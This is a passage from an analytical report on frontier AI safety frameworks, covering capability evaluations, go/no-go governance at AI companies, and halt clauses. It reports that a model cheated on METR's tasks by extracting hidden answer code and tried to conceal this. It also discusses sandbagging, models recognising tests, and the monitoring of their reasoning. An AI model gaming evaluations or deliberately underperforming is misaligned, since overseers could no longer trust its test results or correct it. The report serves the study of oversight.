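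The calculation assumes the tasks are independent. Suppose the 20 tasks fall into four groups of five, and a model that fails one task in a group fails the other four for the same reason. The company then has closer to four pieces of evidence than 20, and the upper bound rises to about 53%. More tasks will help only if they differ from those already in the test.

For a threshold written in words, the company must also explain what failure on the tasks implies. Easy tasks are best for showing that a model hasn't reached a threshold, because a model that can't complete a simple step every attacker needs probably can't help with the whole attack. Tasks meant to show that a model has reached the threshold should be about as hard as the real activity the threshold describes.

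### Acting without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers evaluations including uplift trials, expert red teaming and tests of biological knowledge. From these results, Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would give the kind of help with weapons that ASL-3 is meant to guard against.

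OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Precautionary findings like these let a company act without first proving that a model is dangerous. They are easiest to make when the safeguards are ready and customers will tolerate them. They are much more disruptive when the framework requires a halt, as OpenAI's did for the Critical cyber capabilities that the company couldn't rule out in Astra.

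They also leave the model's real capability uncertain. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) announced that OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. That wording alone doesn't show whether a model is only just capable enough to cause doubt or far over the threshold.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do complex biology in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

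About half of the participants, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. The others could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. OpenAI's biology threshold requires roughly this comparison, with the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6%). A gap that small could easily be chance, but the result doesn't rule out an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

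Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored, a larger share of the AI group got through. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

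A company that regards a doubling as "meaningful" help couldn't use this trial to rule out OpenAI's High threshold, because the range extends past 2. A company that counts only a tripling would have a stronger case, but only for users like these. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so practice alone may not have brought them level with more skilled users. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

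Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Nine months later, the largest public trial of the kind of help ASL-3 concerns still had not settled the question, and Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers, because the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

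| What METR did with the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

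How a company should count cheating attempts depends on the risk. If it wants to know whether the model can do software research, a cheating attempt is a failure because the model didn't do the work. If it is worried about the model breaking out of restricted environments, some of the same attempts are evidence of that skill.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI went further and judged the model below even the High threshold. Both conclusions are plausible, but reasoning from a trend is least reliable for models that depart from it, which are the most important ones to catch.

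### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains two findings that the model had not reached a threshold. In the first, on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to known weapons, but not CB-2, which relate to new ones. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in tests of these capabilities and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 can replace scarce experts.

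This finding is only as reliable as the earlier one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic made with some uncertainty, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic also used a comparison for Claude Sonnet 5, which it found to be below its automated research threshold because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test, according to Sonnet 5's system card. That is a good argument if the stronger model was below the threshold. It is less convincing when each new model is slightly better than the last. If ten models in a row each improve by 5%, the last is about 63% better than the starting point, although each comparison showed only a 5% change.

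In its second finding, on AI research, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace its research staff, and that internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It said external testing was consistent with this. METR had looked at whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, or would do so with Opus 5.5, but it hadn't set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold. The external tests therefore give Anthropic's finding some support but don't confirm it.

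METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmarks gave a figure of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

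Both ranges include 2, so they neither show nor rule out that the pace has doubled. A company that required itself to rule out a doubling would have to treat the threshold as met. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold.

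AI's share of the speed-up also matters. METR put it at about 80%, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is below the "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the system card, but it fits the wording of Anthropic's policy, which requires only that the pace has doubled and that automation is plausibly responsible for a large part of the increase.

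METR acknowledges that its estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years that METR used as a baseline. Outsiders can't easily judge this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying that the details could help other developers move faster.

### How a reading can mislead

A **saturated test**, such as Cybench, no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. A perfect score can't rule out a dangerous capability, and it can't demonstrate one if the test's tasks are easier than the real-world ones. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are fully saturated and that the company is therefore relying on impressions.

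The obvious remedy is to write harder tests. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. This narrowed the estimated ranges for the best models. Five months later, under one way of counting its results, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded what even the enlarged set could reliably measure. Harder tests also take longer to write and run, so they may go out of date before they have been useful enough to justify the effort.

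Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. To counter this, companies can test a helpful-only version, allow more attempts, give the model better tools and invite outside experts to try. These steps can reveal that a model is more capable than earlier tests suggested, but they can't show that nobody will ever elicit more from it. Outsiders often can't tell how thorough a company's elicitation was because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, developers publish too little detail about their tests.

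**Later improvements in tools** can make a correct result out of date. Hong and colleagues point out that since their trial, developers have produced specialised biology systems that make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences. Someone may also connect a model to equipment or software that didn't exist when the company tested it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A company that also retests its model regularly can use a smaller margin. If better tools add about 5 percentage points a month to the model's score, retesting every six months requires a margin of 30 points, while retesting every two months requires only 10. But nobody knows the future rate, and one unusually good tool could use up the whole margin at once. Retesting helps only if the company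 can still act on the result. It can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

A model that recognises a test might deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Failing the test is then no longer good evidence that the model lacks the ability, which matters for every test used to rule out a threshold. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

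One way to check for strategic underperformance is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that the results weren't misleading. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for sandbagging or refusals.

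If a sample of that size contained no cases, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.3% of transcripts. But the bound covers only underperformance that the checker can recognise. Anthropic thinks a model that sandbagged would probably mention it at some point in its reasoning. thezvi doubts this will remain true, and expects it to fail when the stakes are highest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

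METR is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI and METR could catch its cheating and its attempts at concealment, they would probably also catch something worse. It gives part of the credit to OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning, since doing so could teach a model to hide its intentions. However, METR would worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection rather than become safer. METR thinks that ordinary pre-release testing can't distinguish between these explanations, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

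## How the go/no-go decision is made

Once a company has its test results, somebody has to turn them into a decision. For each risk, the procedure can be as short as this:

1. If the upper estimate of the KRI is below its threshold, proceed.
2. If not, and the lower estimate of the KCI meets its requirement, proceed with safeguards.
3. Otherwise, do not proceed.

The upper estimate of the KRI is the most dangerous value consistent with the test results, such as a 95% upper bound. The lower estimate of the KCI is the weakest safeguard performance consistent with those results. The model gets a "go" only if every risk passes at step 1 or step 2. Campos and colleagues propose the same if-then rule and would pause development at step 3, but they don't specify which estimate to compare with the KCI threshold.

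### One run with invented readings

Suppose a company wants to release a model and tracks three risks. Each KRI is the share of difficult tasks the model solves, with a threshold of 20%. Each KCI is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards block, with a requirement of 95%.

| Risk | KRI, best guess | KRI, upper estimate | KCI, best guess | KCI, lower estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
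| Automated AI research | 5% | 9% | Not needed | Not needed | Proceed |
| Biological weapons | 18% | 26% | 98% | 97% | Proceed with safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | 37% | 45% | 96% | 94.2% | Do not proceed |

The company can't release the model yet because of the risk of cyberattacks. Its safeguards blocked 480 of 500 harmful requests (96%), but the true rate could be as low as 94.2%, which is too low for release. If they blocked 96% of 2,000 requests, the lower estimate would rise to about 95.2% and the company could release the model. A no-go decision can therefore mean that the safeguards are too weak or that the company hasn't tested them enough.

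The company should choose the number of requests before it starts. If it keeps adding requests and stops as soon as the lower estimate passes 95%, each look at the data gives it another chance to pass by luck.

If the company had used its best guesses instead, it would have released the model without biology safeguards, because 18% is below the threshold. It would also have accepted the cyber safeguards at 96%.

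Meta has published something close to this procedure for two of its three cyber outcomes. It gives a model ten tries at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, it provisionally rates the model High for the planned deployment and holds that deployment back until it has run harder tests. Meta would confirm the High rating if, for example, the model broke into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. The first test is fairly sensitive, because a model with only a 13% chance of solving each challenge on a single try would be expected to solve 75% of them when given ten.

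Meta's requirements for safeguards look less demanding. In its biology example, a model must respond safely to at least 80% of the prompts in a test called BioTIER, and to at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around the safeguards. Meta says it may raise these figures for riskier models, and it also asks for other evidence, including consistent refusal under the best attacks discovered so far.

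### The decision gates

A company can run the procedure at each of its decision gates, from training to continued release. The table compares two company frameworks with METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable.

| Gate | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Meta, version 2 | METR's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing training | Safeguards once a model reaches Critical | Development of Critical models only if catastrophic risks are acceptable | Approved safety case before each scale-up |
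| Internal deployment | Covers significant new agents; extra safeguards for High cyber models | Cyber tests on the base model; regular assessments of internal use | Safety case for models that can automate AI research |
| Release | Covers every frontier model | Covers every frontier model | Security must match the model's capabilities |
| Continued release | Review if conditions change or safeguards seem to fail | New assessment after a major incident or wider access | New evaluation at least every six months |

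The training gate is the hardest to apply because the model being decided on doesn't exist yet. Under METR's template, the developer has to argue from current test results and scaling laws (which predict performance from training compute) that the next round of training won't take the model past a threshold before the necessary safeguards are in place. A committee and an outside organisation both have to approve the argument. OpenAI's rule for models still in training is less definite. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it chooses a suitable point during development to apply the framework.

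Internal deployment is easy to miss because a model can spread through a company gradually, without a launch date. Meta counts internal use as a form of deployment but says that not all of its requirements apply to every form. OpenAI's November 2026 rules are clearer because they place a safety review between research and internal use.

Google DeepMind's safety cases cover the release gate and, for some models, internal deployment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework is harder to sort by gate because it organises its plans by threshold, but its threshold for misaligned AI also covers internal use.

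A no-go decision after release has little effect once people have downloaded the model, so the decision to release a model openly is effectively final.

### The path of a decision at OpenAI

At OpenAI, a decision starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can find that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

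If the model has reached a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. The SAG can then recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, ask for more testing of them, or find them insufficient and suggest stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions.

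The SAG makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it, but version 2 of the framework doesn't require board approval before release.

OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so a member who expects to recommend against a release depends for reappointment on the people who want to release the model. Leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI states that the SAG has no power to "filibuster". Staff can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information, which makes it harder for leadership to overrule the group quietly.

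In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a report about the staff who prepare this evidence. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team in July and moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. This reporting line probably matters more than whether the staff form a single team, because someone who reports to the head of safety has less reason to play down a bad result than someone whose manager is waiting to launch the product.

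These arrangements may change, since OpenAI is rewriting the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes much of the framework dates to 2023. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

### Anthropic, Meta and the councils

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the go/no-go decision at Anthropic is made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. The decision then goes to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, before the company moves forward. At OpenAI, the board can intervene but doesn't have to see each decision first.

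That description dates from November 2025, three months before Anthropic replaced the policy, so the details may have changed. At the time, the executives used a capability report and a safeguards report, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own two reports parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, some of which require outside review. An outside reviewer can give the board an assessment that doesn't come from the executives whose decision the board is checking.

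Meta divides its process into three stages: anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide.

In the Anticipate stage, Meta's staff write down what they expect the model to be able to do, how Meta plans to deploy it and which existing models it resembles. During development, they compare the model with these similar models and test it further if it does much better than expected. They also look for new threat scenarios, with outside experts where relevant.

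**Evaluate and mitigate.** Meta tests the model before adding safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign a risk level, which determines the security and other measures the model needs. Meta adds safeguards and tests whether they are adequate.

Under Meta's framework, staff assess the residual risk, and the relevant research or product teams review the assessment. The Chief AI Officer or the Director, who works under the Chief AI Officer's supervision, can then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model. It isn't clear that the Director can approve a model alone, because the framework says elsewhere that deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Meta's board oversees compliance but has no stated role in individual decisions.

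Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under version 2.0 of its framework, as the Future of Life Institute quotes it, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council would review and approve the response once a model reached an alert threshold. The quoted wording does not specify which council has the final say.

G42's framework, published in February 2025, gives oversight of its frontier models to a Frontier AI Governance Board. The board consists of the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. It is a committee of managers, not the company's board of directors. It is closer to OpenAI's SAG than to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, although its members come from risk and legal roles.

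### Between go and no-go

Most published frameworks allow several outcomes between full release and no release. OpenAI tells the SAG to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. In April 2026, Meta changed its response to a model rated High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

**Restricted access** reduces the number of people who could misuse the model. In the earlier worked example, safeguards that blocked 80% of attempts by 20 criminal groups left a yearly risk of about 2%. If identity checks kept out half of the groups, the risk would fall to about 1%, which would meet the tolerance without a better filter. This works only if the checks are hard to fool and nobody steals the model. Meta's "limited deployment" category allows only vetted outside parties to use a model. Meta also considers giving defenders, such as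 major software providers, access to capabilities that it withholds from others.

**Staged release** starts with a small group of users and expands if nothing goes wrong. Meta calls a release to a small percentage of its users a controlled deployment, and does a preliminary assessment first if the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier ones. A small stage is good at revealing common problems, such as an easy way around a filter, but much worse at revealing rare ones. If a serious failure happens once in a million conversations, a stage with 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing it, so a first stage with no serious failures is weak evidence that catastrophic risk is low.

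**Added safeguards** let a company keep the planned release. The company has to test the model with the new safeguards before the decision, because earlier tests didn't include them. It can also leave out a feature, such as customer fine-tuning, which could weaken the model's safety training.

**Delay** is useful if the company does something with the time. In the example with three risks, a few more days of testing might show whether the cyber safeguards block 95% of requests. But without a deadline, a company can keep delaying to avoid recording a "no". To prevent this, METR's template requires the developer to halt development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting its evaluation that security is adequate.

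A conditional "go" is justified only while its conditions are met. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. For a release limited to vetted users, one such condition might be that a banned user opens a new account. Writing this down beforehand can help staff recognise the event as a reason to review the decision.

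### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on whether supporters must show that proceeding is safe or opponents must show that it is dangerous. The Space Shuttle Challenger launch is the classic example.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints and let hot gas escape. The company advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it privately. Four senior Thiokol managers then overrode the engineers and recommended launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven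 people on board.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, published its report in June 1986. The engineer Roger Boisjoly testified that at one meeting he and his colleagues had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. He said this reversed the usual practice, in which contractors had to show that they were ready to fly. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice-president who changed his position during the break, testified that they had been unable to prove that the booster wouldn't work.

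The engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they had. The commission noted that the discussion had compared only flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. The full set of flights, including the undamaged ones, did show a pattern, with damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because it uses a dividing line chosen after seeing the results.

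Even without this analysis, the decision procedure would have led to a no-go. Nobody had flown with seals that cold, so the upper estimate of the chance of failure was high, and there was no tested safeguard to compensate. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, but that would not have counted in favour of launching.

Frontier frameworks mostly put the burden of proof on the developer before release. Under METR's template, a developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability must add the required safeguards or halt. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. Meta's provisional High rating likewise applies while the harder cyber tests are unfinished.

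After release, a model tends to stay available unless evidence of a problem appears. OpenAI reviews its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected, and Meta updates its report when a change in circumstances materially alters its assessment. This approach is partly sensible, since months of safe use are informative and sudden withdrawal hurts customers. But a company may miss evidence of problems if it doesn't look for it. Fixed reassessments, such as METR's every six months or Naver's every three, return to the developer some of the burden of showing that the model is safe.

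A rule that places the burden of proof on developers amounts to a ban if they must prove that a model is completely safe, because nobody can. Managers will be tempted to ignore such a rule. The rule is workable only if it specifies how much evidence is enough, for instance a 95% upper confidence bound below the threshold on agreed tasks.

### The case for executive discretion

OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the company's safety advisers, and there are reasonable arguments for this. Most thresholds describe capabilities in words, so someone has to interpret them. Tests can also be wrong in either direction. If a developer accidentally trained a model on the test questions, the model might cross a KRI threshold, and a rigid rule would then block a harmless release. An executive can also weigh considerations that the rule omits, such as the model's benefit to people who defend computer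 networks.

Speed is another argument for letting OpenAI's leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If a released model turns out to be dangerous, the company may need to restrict it within hours, and waiting for a committee to meet could make things worse. This may be one reason for OpenAI's rule against filibusters, but the rule also covers decisions to release a model, which are rarely so urgent. OpenAI could still respond quickly if it let leadership act alone only to reduce access and gave the SAG a deadline for its advice on releases. It already has a fast track for the SAG to review urgent risks.

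Leaving the decision to the discretion of a single named executive also makes it clear who is responsible. If a committee, an officer and a board must all agree, each may assume that another has checked the evidence.

### The case for rules, vetoes and separate officers

The executive who makes the decision is also under the most pressure to say yes. Campos and colleagues argue that without independent challenge, senior managers are likely to put deadlines and performance ahead of safety. OpenAI faces considerable pressure. According to ETV Bharat, it was preparing in August 2026 for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, while its rival Anthropic was growing faster.

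Executives may also not hear about a problem. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have incentives to pass on good news, so only a small fraction of the bad news reaches the top. If each of four levels passes on 70% of the bad news, about 24% reaches executives. At NASA, the officials with final authority over the Challenger launch never learned that Thiokol had first recommended against it.

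A binding rule can help people resist pressure to launch, provided that they can't waive it themselves. After finding serious seal damage in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further shuttle launches. The manager of the booster project then waived it for each flight, including Challenger's. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had no system that required all levels of management to consider such waivers. An AI company with strict thresholds could have the same weakness if the executive in charge of a launch can also grant exceptions.

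Campos and colleagues propose separating the roles. Senior managers would own particular risks and make the decisions, while a chief risk officer would run the risk management process and challenge those decisions without making them. The board would oversee the managers, and auditors would independently check the arrangement. The Rogers Commission similarly recommended that NASA's safety office report directly to the head of the agency, after finding that nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion on the eve of the Challenger launch.

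By this standard, several AI companies combine roles that should be separate. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for the risk assessment and, under one part of the framework, can approve the deployment. Under the arrangement described in 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shared the decision with the chief executive. OpenAI separates advice from decisions, but its leadership can appoint the advisers, which weakens the separation.

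A risk officer who only advises can be ignored, while one who approves releases starts to share responsibility for the company's deadlines. A veto partly solves this problem, because an officer who can block a release but not order one has less reason to look for ways to approve it. Suppose the chief executive and the risk officer would each wrongly approve 10% of unsafe releases. If their mistakes are independent and both must agree, they approve only 1% of unsafe releases. But if each would also wrongly block 10% of safe releases, together they block 19%. If both rely on the same flawed report, they will often make the same mistake and the veto will add much less protection, so the officer also needs the power to order separate tests.

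A veto-holder may also be too cautious, since people blame them for a disaster but seldom for delaying a useful product. Letting the chief executive appeal to the board would limit this, as long as the board sees the veto-holder's reasons and the appeal is recorded.

A company could let its chief executive stop any release, even one that passes every test, but require the agreement of the risk officer or the board to proceed when the procedure gives a "no". The chief executive could then act on dangers that the indicators miss. This arrangement would still block some harmless releases when a test is wrong, and it wouldn't prevent an executive from influencing the thresholds or the choice of tests beforehand. To limit that influence, the company could have the risk officer approve both before anyone sees the results.

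## Commitments to halt, and their exceptions

A halt clause is a company's promise to stop training a model, or stop using it internally, if the risk becomes too high. This is harder than following a no-go decision before a release, when the company only has to withhold the model, because it has to interrupt work that its competitors may be continuing.

### What a halt clause must specify

A usable halt clause specifies what triggers it, which activity stops, who gives the order, when work can resume, and what happens to models that customers already have.

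OpenAI requires a halt when a model reaches the Critical level in any of OpenAI's three areas. It requires extra safeguards, but not a halt, for models it only forecasts will reach that level. This leaves open what to do about a model that might be Critical, such as Astra in August 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Without that documentation, training would stop by default, even if nobody had noticed a danger.

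A commitment to halt needs a precise description of the activity to be stopped, because "development" ranges from the first training run to the tests that show whether a model is safe. A company that stopped all of it couldn't gather the evidence it needs to resume. In August, OpenAI stopped some training but kept running smaller experiments to check how its models behaved.

The word "pause" is just as vague. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay that reporters described in two ways. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that it had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November. A company can keep building more capable models during a pause in releases.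 If it postpones pre-training instead, it can still sell the models it has.

Whoever orders a halt must also be able to carry it out quickly. OpenAI expects staff who can't quickly dismiss a top-priority alert to pause the activity themselves. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch.

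OpenAI's condition for resuming is weak if taken literally. The company promises to halt until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so it could resume after only writing them down. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, and OpenAI presumably intends the same here.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It still hadn't published a new version when it placed Astra at that level on 1 September 2026. It therefore had to decide what would count as adequate while work on the model was waiting, when a strict answer would be most disruptive.

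After releasing a model, a company can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it. Anthropic's May 2025 policy was unusually explicit about these steps. If a model needed safeguards that weren't ready and temporary measures couldn't control the risk, Anthropic would withdraw it and offer a less capable model instead. If the missing safeguards were protections against theft, Anthropic would delete the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

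The table compares the clauses of five companies. The Google DeepMind row combines the safety case rules from version 3.0 with the decision-makers and follow-up described in version 2.0.

| Company and version | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | Condition for resuming | Released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Model reaches Critical | Further development | Chief executive or designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Review if safeguards seem to fail |
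| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No fixed trigger that applies regardless of rivals | Nothing automatically | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, as described in 2025 | Not fixed in advance | Covered by regular risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Model reaches a Critical Capability Level without an approved safety case | Release, and some large-scale internal use | A company council | Council accepts the safety case | Company may update the safety case and safeguards |
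| Meta, version 2 | Model is rated Critical | Development and release | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Safeguards reduce risk to Moderate | New assessment after a major incident |
| xAI, August 2025 | Running the system would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe | The running system | No named officer | xAI has a more targeted response | The clause applies to them directly |

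xAI's clause is written for an emergency, so it is strongest where the others are weakest. It allows a complete shutdown of a system in use, but gives little guidance about a model that looks dangerous in training.

Meta's framework gives two different conditions for resuming development. A summary table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The accompanying text is stricter and requires tested safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate or lower. Meta also observes that the security a Critical model needs, such as restricting access to very few people, is incompatible with active development by a larger team. Meta's previous framework summarised its response to a Critical model as "Stop development", which the current one changes to "Develop with Mitigations".

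### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to commit to more than withdrawing a released model. Under its May 2025 policy, it would pause training a model that proved as capable as one requiring stronger security, until that security was in place. It also promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable in absolute terms, whether or not other developers did the same.

Version 3.0 of the policy ended that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make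 sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept some of its earlier commitments, including the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, points out that other commitments became recommendations for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that at certain thresholds a developer should have to make a strong argument that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

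Anthropic replaced the old promise with three things, the first of which is a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic calls them goals rather than "hard commitments", though it says it will try not to weaken one just because it can't meet it. Missing a goal would embarrass Anthropic but wouldn't halt any of its work.

Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of training and releasing its models justify the risks. This is a different question from whether the required safeguards are in place. A company could decide that even a high risk is justified if it expects the benefits to be greater.

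Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. It promises to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

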